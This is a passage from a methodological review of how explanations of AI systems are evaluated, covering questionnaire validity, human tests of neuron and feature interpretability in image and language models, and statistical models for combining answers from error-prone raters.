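The average is S, so acquiescence cancels out. The mean of the raw answers is 3 + A, so subtracting 3 from it estimates acquiescence, which is 0 for Anna and 1 for Ben. The cancellation is incomplete at the ends of the scale. Because 6 is not an option, a fully satisfied person with Ben's habit would answer 5, 5, 2 and 2, and would score 4.5 instead of 5.

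Reversing statements can make scores harder to interpret. A satisfied participant who misses the change of direction and answers 5 throughout gets a score of 3, just like a neutral participant who agrees with everything. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, add that even careful readers may not see the reversed statement as the intended opposite, especially if they come from another culture. People with no strong view may also reasonably give similar answers to both versions. Plain opposites such as "I am still unsure" should cause less trouble than an added "not", which is easy to overlook, but interviews are the way to check this.

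### Answer options that name the content

Another way to limit acquiescence is to avoid agree-or-disagree questions. Hoffman and colleagues print the same trust question in two forms. In one, participants rate how predictable the tool's actions are, from "not at all predictable" to "completely predictable". In the other, they agree or disagree that its outputs "are very predictable".

Some people tend to agree with any statement, which biases their answers to agree-disagree items. Disagreement is also ambiguous in this format. A participant who finds the tool fairly predictable and one who finds it erratic could both disagree that it is *very* predictable. They would choose different answers if the options were descriptions such as "fairly predictable" and "erratic". Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless recommend the agree-disagree form for measuring trust, partly to match the format of their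 satisfaction scale.

Response options that name the content don't stop participants from favouring one end of the scale or giving the answer they think the researcher wants. Each question also needs its own labels, which take longer to write and read. For a short questionnaire about explanations, the extra time is worth it to avoid both acquiescence and reverse-worded items.

### Factor analysis

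Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many separate things a set of items measures. It treats each answer as partly the result of an unseen quantity, called a factor:

answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

The loading is how strongly the item depends on the factor, and the intercept is the expected answer when the factor is at zero, which is usually set to the factor's average. Items that depend on the same factor correlate with one another. In an exploratory analysis, researchers use these correlations to decide how many factors there are and which items to drop. They then run a confirmatory analysis on a fresh sample, because a structure chosen to fit one set of answers will also fit some of the chance patterns in those answers.

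Reverse-worded items can create a factor that reflects only their wording. Scharowski and Perrig cite research showing that this can happen if just 10 per cent of participants answer carelessly. Their main example is a 12-item questionnaire on trust in automation, in which seven items express trust and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Its developers meant it to measure a single construct, but later analyses found two factors.

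*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) reports that two factors also fit better for AI systems. It suggests that trust and distrust may be separate constructs, because their correlations with other measures differed in more than sign. But acquiescence could produce such a difference when the other measure also uses agree-disagree items. People who agree with everything score high on trust, distrust and the other measure, which strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by writing both trust and distrust items in both directions and checking whether the factors follow the content or the wording.

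### What a high Cronbach's alpha means

Internal consistency is the degree to which answers to the items in a scale go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with similar variances and an average correlation of r:

α = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Researchers commonly accept a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 or more. But alpha rises with the number of items, even if the items are no more strongly correlated with each other. In *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024), an 18-item scale of cognitive trust has an alpha of 0.98 and a 9-item scale of affective trust has an alpha of 0.96. Both figures imply an average correlation between items of about 0.73, so the first scale's alpha is higher because it has more items.

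A high alpha also does not show what the items have in common. Suppose the answers to eight positive statements are correlated only because some participants agree more readily than others, and this tendency accounts for half the variance in each answer. The average correlation is then 0.5, and alpha is 0.89. Asking nearly the same question several times also raises alpha. Alpha is usually calculated from answers given in one sitting, so it does not show whether people would give the same answers a week later.

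Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation of 0.71 between items. By the formula for alpha, eight items with that correlation would have an alpha of 0.95, so one of these figures is probably wrong. They also do not state whose answers they used. The only answers they had described by then were practitioners' judgments of whether each item was essential.

### Correlations with other measures

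Comparing a scale with other scales gives better evidence of validity. The evidence is convergent if the scale correlates highly with measures of the same or a closely related construct, and discriminant if its correlation with measures of different constructs is clearly lower.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared written explanations with highlighted words for a system that detects fake product reviews. They answered two or three items on each of six constructs, and the alphas ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. The table gives estimated correlations between four of the constructs, corrected for random error:

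| | Satisfaction | Understandability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 0.99 | | |
| Trust | 0.95 | 0.97 | |
| Mental effort | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Researchers usually want correlations between constructs to stay below 0.85 or 0.90. Here, satisfaction, understandability and trust practically measured the same thing. The study attributes this to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every answer. It analysed the constructs separately but treats differences between them as provisional. The written explanations were rated significantly better on all six constructs, but these six results are far from independent.

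Mental effort seems distinct from the other ratings, but the wording of the answer options may be part of the reason. They ran from "Much better Language-based" to "Much better Word-highlighting", even for a statement that one explanation was more mentally demanding. Some participants may have picked the explanation they preferred and others the one that took more effort, which would lower the correlations between mental effort and the other ratings.

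### When groups use a scale differently

Before comparing two groups' average scores, researchers should check measurement invariance, which means that the items work the same way in both groups. In the factor equation, the groups need the same factors, loadings and intercepts.

Suppose software engineers and ordinary users are equally satisfied with an explanation. Both groups average 4 on three items. On a fourth, about whether the explanation has enough detail, users average 4 and engineers average 3, because engineers are used to full documentation. The scale mean is 4.0 for users and 3.75 for engineers, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that engineers are less satisfied. A test of invariance compares a model in which both groups have the same intercepts with one in which the intercepts can differ between groups. If the model with differing intercepts fits clearly better, the researcher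 can drop the fourth item or allow for the difference.

The test can miss a general tendency to agree when all the items are worded positively. If people in one country agree half a point more with every item, they will appear half a point more satisfied, and the intercepts will still appear equal. With a balanced scale, the researcher would see that they also agree more with the reverse-worded items.

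### Two recent scales

*Perceived System Predictability* introduces a scale for how well people feel they can predict a system. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) measures how well people feel they understand a feature, meaning an input variable such as "debt" or "total cholesterol" rather than a pattern inside a network. This scale has one version for numerical variables and one for categorical variables.

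The table reports two common measures of how well a factor model fits. CFI compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and 1 is best. RMSEA measures the mismatch that remains between the model and the data, and 0 is best. Researchers commonly consider the fit good if CFI is at least 0.95 and RMSEA is at most 0.06.

| | Feature Understandability Scale | Perceived System Predictability scale |
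|---|---|---|
| Early checks | 6 experts, 5 people in focus groups, 89 in a pilot | 6 experts, 25 people in interviews |
| Main samples | 720 to find the factors, 720 to confirm them | 200 to choose items, 200 to apply the scale |
| Final items | 8 (numerical) or 9 (categories) | 6, from a pool of 60 |
| Factors | Two | One, or three that correlate at about 0.9 |
| CFI | 0.989 and 0.991 | 0.997 with one factor |
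| RMSEA | 0.092 and 0.079 | 0.045 with one factor |
| Link to behaviour | No test | Correlation of 0.05 with correct predictions |

Rossberg and colleagues had much larger samples, and two factors fitted their data much better than one. The numerical version exceeded their RMSEA limit of 0.08. They attribute this to the small size of the model and the type of data, and point to good results on other measures of fit. The confirming sample consisted of new people, but they rated the same nine variables as the first sample, so the structure may not hold for other variables. Rossberg and colleagues leave retesting and measurement invariance to future work.

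The scale's second factor is also a doubtful measure of understanding. Its three items cover whether the variable should be used, whether it is important and whether it may fairly influence the outcome. Someone can understand what a postcode is and still object to its use in mortgage decisions. When a focus group proposed rating variables for fairness and bias, the researchers set the idea aside as unrelated to understanding, yet the final scale includes a fairness item. Anyone using the scale to pick understandable variables should examine the two factors separately.

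Schuff and colleagues tested their factor model on the same 200 people whose answers had decided which items to keep, which probably made the model seem to fit better than it does. Cronbach's alpha was 0.961 in this sample and 0.874 in the next. The first sample saw five invented systems designed to differ in predictability, and such differences between participants raise alpha.

In the second study, participants saw 20 outputs of a simple program that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative, then predicted its output for new sentences. Their scores on the new predictability scale correlated 0.25 with a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, 0.56 with trust, and 0.86 with an existing scale that covers transparency, understandability and predictability. Schuff and colleagues consider trust and the existing scale related to the new scale but distinct from it. But correcting for random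 error with the alphas of the new and existing scales (0.874 and 0.852) raises the 0.86 correlation to about 0.99. On this evidence, the new scale measures almost the same thing as the existing one.

The correlation between felt predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05, which could easily be chance. However, in a statistical model that also accounted for trust, completion time and the version of the program, people with higher predictability scores made moderately better predictions, while people with higher trust made worse ones. This is a reason to study the scale further, but it does not justify replacing a prediction test with its six questions.

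All the items in both scales are agree-disagree statements for which agreement raises the score, so acquiescence can raise scores on both.

### Satisfied with a false explanation

In these checks, experts compare items with a definition, and factor analysis and correlations compare people's answers with other answers. None of the checks involves the inner workings of an AI system, so a scale can pass them all and still give a high score to a false explanation, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1.

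The restaurant-review study shows that people's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to its faithfulness. The program adds up a fixed score for each word, so the researchers knew exactly how it decided. Heat maps and bar charts displayed the same information about these scores. People who saw heat maps felt better able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts, but their predictions were no better. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people's predictions got worse, but they did not feel noticeably less able to predict it.

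Researchers can also lose the distinction by relabelling a scale. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) gave 15 people the seven satisfaction items to measure correctness, completeness, coherence and usefulness in context. The framework Sunny cites for these terms defines correctness as faithfulness to the system. The participants could not check that, and their answers show only how satisfied they felt.

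## How are explanations of single neurons and features tested on people?

A study of a single neuron can have a nearly complete answer key, unlike a questionnaire about a model's written account. Researchers can run the network on any input and record the neuron's activation, which is the number it produces for that input. They can also calculate activations for learned features. "Unit" refers to either a neuron or a learned feature.

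Researchers usually work out what a unit detects from the inputs that activate it most. If the top nine photographs all show stripes, the unit probably detects stripes. Another method, feature visualisation, starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Supporters argue that this isolates what the unit detects. For instance, photographs of dogs that activate an eye detector also show the rest of the face, while a synthetic image might show only eyes. But the raw results look noisy, so researchers add constraints to make them look more natural, and these constraints may change what the images reveal.

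### Find the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) used an early test with a known answer to study topic models, which are programs that find groups of related words in a collection of documents. Participants saw six words, such as "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", and picked the one that did not belong. Five were the most probable words in a topic. The sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it would not stand out just for being rare.

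Guessing finds the intruder 17 per cent of the time, and people should do much better if the topic makes sense to them. Eight workers judged each set. In one set of mostly political words, seven of them picked "taxis", which the model itself had put in the topic, instead of the intruder. People did worst on topics from the type of model that was usually best at predicting unseen text. Chang and colleagues suggest that this model's topics were related to one another, so an intruder from one could almost fit another. The score therefore depends on the choice of intruder as well as on the topic.

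Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the idea to features of a small language model. The rater sees five short passages with some words highlighted and has to find the intruder, the one that does not activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose divided each feature's activations into ten bands by strength and took the other four passages from the same band. Human raters found the intruder 65 per cent of the time over all bands and 78 per cent in the strongest bands, against 20 per cent by chance. Paulo and Belrose tested only 56 features and did the rating themselves, so people who know less about such features might score lower.

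### One trial with two panels

For image networks, most experiments follow a design from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A trial goes like this:

1. The left panel shows nine images that activate the unit very little, and the right panel shows nine that activate it strongly.
2. Two new photographs appear between the panels. One activates the unit strongly and the other very little.
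3. The participant picks the photograph that belongs with the right panel, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows which answer was correct.

The ten people in the first experiment were right 92 per cent of the time when the panels held photographs, 82 per cent when they held synthetic images, and close to the chance rate of 50 per cent when there were no panels. By the two-option formula, the first two scores correspond to d′ values of about 2.0 and 1.3. The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was again higher with photographs (91 per cent) than with synthetic images (72 per cent). People who knew about neural networks did not score significantly better than people unfamiliar with them.

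Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were and rated them neutral on average, but the images still helped them choose correctly. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised by correct answers and could not tell how participants had reached them.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance, so the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. Reference photographs may also have had an advantage over synthetic images because they came from the same collection as the query images and could show the same kinds of object. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to test with photographs, but it leaves open whether participants found the pattern the unit detects or only matched objects.

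### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

If people know what causes a unit to respond, they should be able to predict how covering part of an image changes its response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowd workers. Participants saw a photograph that strongly activated a unit and two copies of it, one with a square placed where it reduced the activation most and the other with a square placed where it reduced the activation least. They had to say which copy activated the unit more.

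| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other forms | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

People could beat chance without any reference images because units often respond to the main object. The researchers' rule of picking the copy that hid less of the main object would have scored 63 per cent. Reference images added 7 points out of a possible 40, a normalised gain of about 18 per cent. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

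The ten-point advantage of photographs also disappeared in the new task. The move from the laboratory to crowd workers does not explain this, because photographs again did better when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the older task online. In the new task, both options are copies of the same photograph, so recognising the type of object doesn't help people choose between them. This fits the suspicion that object matching had raised scores in the older task, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

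### Nine networks and harder images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the two-panel task to compare nine image networks. They collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets brought no improvement over GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old by then.

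For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the task with less extreme query images, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations instead of the very top and bottom. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it dropped almost to chance. Units that were easy with extreme images were not always easy with the less extreme ones. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images, so the harder images were not obviously a different kind of case. A score of 80 per cent on the extreme images is therefore weak evidence that people can predict a unit's ordinary behaviour.

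Testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) replaces the participants with models that imitate human judgements of visual similarity and pick the odd one out. This saves money, but any error in how the models imitate human perception affects the score.

### Matching objects instead of finding the pattern

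Suppose the right panel shows cluttered scenes with no obvious common element, and the left panel shows monkeys. If one query image shows a monkey, a participant can reject it and choose the other without knowing what the unit detects. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2024) calls this a semantic confound. A unit that detects fish scales has a similar problem, because the images that activate it most will show fish and those that activate it least will show something else. A participant who thinks "fish" gets the right answer without noticing the scales.

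The study, which they revised in March 2026, compares neurons with learned features. A network may represent more patterns than it has neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Learned features are meant to separate these patterns. For each of 80 neurons in a network called ResNet50, Colin and colleagues took the 300 photographs that activated it most and looked at the activity of the neuron's whole layer. They then used an algorithm to approximate that activity as a sum of ten patterns:

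activity on a photograph ≈ z₁ × pattern 1 + z₂ × pattern 2 + … + z₁₀ × pattern 10

The weights z and the entries in the patterns cannot be negative. The researchers compared the neuron with one learned feature, which was the pattern, out of the ten, that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.

The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 133, 130 and 129 completed them successfully. Each person did 40 two-panel trials, either all about neurons or all about learned features. The first experiment followed the older design. In the second, the researchers tried to remove the confound by choosing a new left panel. They looked up the category labels of the photographs on the right and searched the 400 least activating photographs for nine with the same labels. If there were none, they widened the category step by step. This worked for all but one unit, which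 they dropped. The third experiment applied the same control to another network, VGG16.

| Experiment | Network | Left panel | Learned features | Neurons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Any weakly activating photographs | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| II | ResNet50 | Weakly activating photographs with matching categories | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| III | VGG16 | Weakly activating photographs with matching categories | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

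Learned features scored higher than neurons in all three experiments. On ResNet50, the control increased their lead from 4.7 to 8.9 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the 4.2-point increase has a margin of about 3 and is probably not just chance. Most of the increase came from a 2.6-point drop in the neurons' score, as one would expect if participants had been getting some of the neuron trials right by matching objects. The learned features' score rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

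Colin and colleagues checked the trials by hand and report "only partial success" in removing the confound. A widened category may be so broad that the panels still look quite different. The control, as they describe it, also applies to the left panel but not to the wrong query image, so if only the correct query shows a fish, participants can still match it to the fish on the right. A stricter design would match all four parts of the screen, so that both queries show fish and only one has visible scales.

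### Right answers by elimination

In a later paper, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people could do by elimination. They kept the weakly activating images on the left but replaced those on the right with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what it detects. Participants should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for another network, ViT-B/32.

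In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83 per cent against 80. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, leaving about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues rightly conclude that raw scores cannot be compared across networks, but the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points above its baseline, and ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. As shares of the possible gain, their actual gains are 57.5 and 56.9 per cent, which are almost equal.

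### What the strongest activations leave out

In another common kind of study, participants see a description of a unit with some inputs that strongly activate it, and say whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this measures only recall:

recall = inputs that activate the unit and fit the description / inputs that activate the unit

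precision = inputs that activate the unit and fit the description / inputs that fit the description

overlap = inputs that do both / inputs that do at least one

Suppose a neuron responds only to dalmatians. In a collection of 1,000 photographs, 10 show dalmatians, 90 show other dogs and 200 show other animals. Four of the dalmatians are puppies.

| Description | Photographs that fit | Of these, activate the neuron | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
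|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dalmatians" | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Dogs" | 100 | 10 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| "Animals" | 300 | 10 | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| "Dalmatian puppies" | 4 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 40% |

A participant who sees only the ten dalmatians will correctly say that they are all dogs, so "dogs" gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about the 90 other dogs. Precision has the opposite fault. It gives "dalmatian puppies" the same score as "dalmatians", and only the overlap identifies "dalmatians" as the right description.

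Testing an explanation only on the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly can also overstate how much of the neuron's behaviour it covers. Suppose the neuron also responds, less strongly, to 30 photographs of chessboards. The ten strongest photographs still show only dalmatians, so "dalmatians" still scores 100 per cent on them. But its recall over all 40 photographs that activate the neuron is only 25 per cent, because it covers just ten of them.

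Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by spoiling good descriptions. In one test they added false labels at random until twice as many inputs were labeled as fitting the description, and in the other they removed half of the true labels. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Adding false labels did not lower recall for any neuron. Only five measures passed both tests: overlap, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

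Adding a few random inputs does not solve the problem. When half the sample came from the strongest activations and half was random, correlation fell for only 60 per cent of neurons after the researchers added false labels. In the dalmatian example, a random sample of 25 photographs would contain only about two dogs of other breeds, and if dogs were ten times rarer it would usually contain none. It is better to include other breeds on purpose, then weight the answers by how common each kind of photograph is. At least one crowdsourced study instead samples inputs across all levels of activation.

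The two-panel task has the same weakness, even though participants see no description. Someone who thinks the neuron detects dogs will choose a dalmatian over a teapot. If the wrong photograph is a random one that does not activate the neuron, it will show another dog only 9 per cent of the time. A participant who guesses in those cases and answers correctly in the rest will score 95 per cent, even though the description "dogs" has an overlap of only 10 per cent. Using the least activating photographs could make the task even easier.

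### Pointing to the feature in a new image

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* also introduces a task in which participants click where they expect to find a learned feature in a new photograph, so there is no wrong option to eliminate. Beforehand, they see a synthetic image of the feature and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with heat maps that show where the feature is active.

The researchers compare the click with a heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the map's average. The score is then:

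if p is less than m: score = 0.5 × p / m

otherwise: score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

If 70 per cent of pixels are below the average value and the participant clicks on a pixel with a higher value than 94 per cent of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30, or 0.9. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5, the score for a pixel of average value, as chance. But clicks scattered evenly over the photograph would average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the share of pixels below the average value. In this example, they would average only 0.40. The expected score for random clicking therefore varies between features, and it is lower when the activity is concentrated in a small area.

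People tend to click on the main object, where many important features are active, and this could push their scores above 0.5 even if they have learned nothing about the feature. Researchers could measure this effect with a control group that sees the new photograph without any information about the feature.

The full study analysed results from 377 participants and six networks, including a second task in which people described features in words. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre report that about 40 people per network did the clicking task. Two of the networks, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are general-purpose networks that learned from images alone or from images with captions. The table gives median clicking scores out of 100 for two ways of making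 the heat map, and average confidence in the description task on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Network | Score, RISE heat map | Score, HSIC heat map | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 3.68 |

Participants were most confident about describing features from DINOv2, but these features were the hardest to locate on the main measure, so confidence would have been a poor substitute for the test.

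Colin and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose networks are less interpretable than ViT-B, which is similar in size. These networks score below ViT-B with both heat maps, but DINOv3 trails it by 6.4 points with one and 1.4 with the other. Changing the heat map also moves ViT-S from second place to fourth. The answer key is itself the output of an explanation method, so some apparent human errors may be errors in the heat map.

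A network's clicking score also had no significant link to its performance on tasks such as classification. This agrees with the 2023 finding that scale did not help, but with six networks, only a very strong link would have been significant.

### Does recognising a pattern amount to understanding the unit?

Paulo and Belrose argue that a person understands a feature if they can tell intuitively which examples activate it, even if they can't put the pattern into words. This standard is reasonable for a feature such as a texture with no common name, because requiring a description would make the score depend on the participant's vocabulary.

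But recognition is weak evidence of understanding when the examples are easy. To show that people understand the dalmatian neuron, a study needs examples that someone with a nearly correct idea would get wrong. These include other breeds, images that activate the neuron weakly, and edited photographs, such as a dalmatian without its spots. The covered-patch experiment included edited images, and reference images helped only a little in that experiment.

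A person who could predict every activation of a unit still might not know how the unit affects the network's output. A unit that responds to dalmatians might help the network name the breed, or it might have almost no effect on the answer. Colin and colleagues partly addressed this in the neuron study by checking that the learned features influenced the network's decisions about as much as the neurons did. To find out what a particular unit contributes, researchers have to intervene on it, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced the "Texas" feature. Researchers could then test people's understanding by asking them which of two answers the network will give after such a change.

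Learned features may also not be stable parts of the network. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reran the algorithm that extracts the features from a different random starting point, and only about half of the features from CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in the second run. Leaving out the unmatched features changed the clicking scores by at most 3.3 points for any network, so people could locate features about equally well whether or not the algorithm found them again.

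## How can answers from error-prone raters be combined?

To test a description of a neuron on ordinary inputs, researchers need to know which inputs fit the description, and they usually rely on people who make mistakes. For example, a description might say that a neuron detects lizards. If 1 per cent of the photographs in a collection show a lizard and each rater answers wrongly 13 per cent of the time, then in 10,000 photographs a rater will say yes to 87 of the 100 with a lizard, but also to 1,287 of the 9,900 without one. A photograph that gets a yes from one rater therefore has only a 6 per cent chance of showing a lizard.

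If raters err independently, two yeses mean a 31 per cent chance and three mean 75 per cent. These figures come from Bayes' rule, which updates the odds of a lizard with each answer:

odds after = odds before × [(1 − η)/η]^(number of yeses − number of noes)

The odds start at 1 to 99. With an error rate η of 0.13, each yes multiplies them by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each no divides them by the same factor.

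### Majority vote

With two yeses and one no, the no cancels one yes, so the chance of a lizard is back to 6 per cent. A majority vote would still count the photograph as a lizard. Only about 17 per cent of the photographs that a majority of three raters accepted would show a lizard.

Majority vote fails here because it ignores how rare lizards are. It also treats all raters as equally good. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) says practice has repeatedly shown this assumption to be false. Bayes' rule with one error rate for all raters fixes only the first problem. The researcher also has to supply that error rate, usually from items with known answers, and an estimate of how common the concept is.

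### Separate error rates for each rater

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to measure errors in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. For yes-or-no questions, its model gives each rater a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between estimating these rates from the probable answers and estimating the probable answers from the rates.

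Here are three raters' answers about ten photographs:

| Photographs | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | yes | yes | yes | lizard |
| 4–5 | no | yes | no | no lizard |
| 6–7 | no | no | yes | no lizard |
| 8 | no | yes | yes | lizard |
| 9–10 | no | no | no | no lizard |

One cycle goes like this:

1. Take the majority's answers as a first guess, which gives four lizards and six other photographs.
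2. Estimate each rater's rates from that guess. Rater A said yes to 3 of the 4 lizards and none of the 6 others. Raters B and C each said yes to all 4 lizards and 2 of the 6 others. With the usual addition of 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, the hit rate is 70 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B and C, and the false-alarm rates are 7 and 36 per cent.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of a lizard in each photograph. For photograph 8, the calculation is:

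lizard: 0.4 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.097

no lizard: 0.6 × 0.93 × 0.357 × 0.357 = 0.071

probability of a lizard = 0.097 / (0.097 + 0.071) = 58%

In the next cycle, the algorithm counts photograph 8 as 0.58 of a lizard when it estimates the rates again. By the end of that cycle, the probability that the photograph shows a lizard is 48 per cent, and it then keeps falling slowly. The model's final answer matches A's rather than the majority's, because B and C often say yes when nobody else does. A real study would need far more than ten photographs, because with so few, a result like this could depend on a single answer.

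The raters do not all have to judge every item. The user's guide for Stan, a program for statistical modelling, notes that the model extends easily to incomplete data. But two raters are too few to determine all the unknowns. Their answers can combine in four ways, which gives three independent proportions, while the model has five unknowns: two rates for each rater and the share of lizards. Three raters give seven independent proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough.

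With only two raters, the researcher needs outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models and set the starting values from 400 human-labelled items. Keeping the human labels fixed in every cycle would constrain the result more than using them only at the start.

Even with many raters, the model does not determine which answer goes with which group of photographs. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that the model fits the data equally well if one swaps the two answers and exchanges every rater's rates to match. The researcher has to choose between these two versions, for example by assuming that a particular rater does better than chance.

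The Dawid-Skene model's gain over majority vote depends on how the raters err. Tutorial slides from EACL (2021), a computational linguistics conference, describe a set of 800 items on which the model was right about 93 per cent of the time, 3 percentage points more than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, a 2026 paper, compared the two methods in simulations with three raters per item. When errors did not depend on the true answer, Dawid-Skene was right 88.7 per cent of the time and majority vote 85.4 per cent. When they did, the figures were 88.1 and 79.4 per cent, because majority vote cannot correct for raters who err mostly in one direction.

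Separate rates are hard to estimate for raters who answer only a few questions. In one data set that Paun and colleagues used, half of the 294 raters had labelled 13 items or fewer, while the most active had labelled 3,395. A hierarchical version of the model handles this by pulling each rater's estimated rates towards the group average, most strongly for those with the least data. Across four data sets, Paun and colleagues found that models that allowed for differences between raters generally did better than those that didn't, although estimating each rater's rates separately could fit chance patterns.

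### Hard items make raters err together

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is known. That assumption fails if some items are harder than others. Suppose raters make no errors on half of the photographs but each errs 26 per cent of the time on the other half, perhaps because the animal is small or partly hidden. The average error rate is still 13 per cent, but three raters are all wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time instead of 0.2 per cent. If the researcher doesn't know which photographs are hard, three yeses mean the chance of a lizard is 45 per cent instead of 75 per cent.

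GLAD, a model that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, adds a number for each item:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / [1 + exp(−ability × easiness)]

A rater with an ability of 1 is right 88 per cent of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, and 62 per cent on an item with an easiness of 0.5. For a rater with an ability of 2, the figures are 98 and 73 per cent, respectively. All raters are guessing on an item with an easiness of 0.

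Models like this need many answers per item and many items per rater. If three raters split two to one on a photograph, the photograph could be hard or one rater could have been careless. The model can distinguish these cases only by using the raters' answers to other photographs.

### Severe and lenient raters

For ratings on a scale, the usual problem is severity, since one person's 3 may be another's 5. Many-facet Rasch models, which are common in educational testing, estimate severity together with quality. For a study of explanations, the model would be:

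ln[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold for k

Each explanation has a quality and each rater has a severity. Each question also has a difficulty, because scoring well on completeness may be harder than scoring well on readability. The threshold reflects how hard it is to move up to a given point on the scale.

Suppose an explanation of quality 1 goes to a rater of severity 1, and an explanation of quality 0 goes to a lenient rater of severity −1. If difficulty and threshold are both 0, the better explanation is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4, while the worse one is 2.7 times as likely to get a 4 as a 3. Raw scores would probably rank the worse explanation higher. The model can correct this if the two raters have scored some of the same explanations, or if shared explanations connect them through a chain of other raters. Without such a link, a severe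 rater looks the same as one who happened to get bad explanations.

The model also assumes that each rater is equally severe towards every explanation, so it does not fit someone who is strict about technical explanations and generous about simple ones. Severity is only relative, with the average rater usually set to 0, so the estimates do not change if all raters are one point too generous.

| Method | What it assumes, besides independent errors | What data it needs |
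|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | To be the best rule: equally good raters, equal error rates in both directions, and yes and no equally common | Several answers per item |
| Bayes' rule with one error rate | Equally good raters and equal error rates in both directions | Several answers per item, the error rate, and an estimate of how common each answer is |
| Dawid-Skene | Each rater has the same error rates on all items with the same true answer | At least three overlapping raters, with many items each, or known answers |
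| Ability and difficulty | The same items are hard for everyone | Many answers per item and many items per rater |
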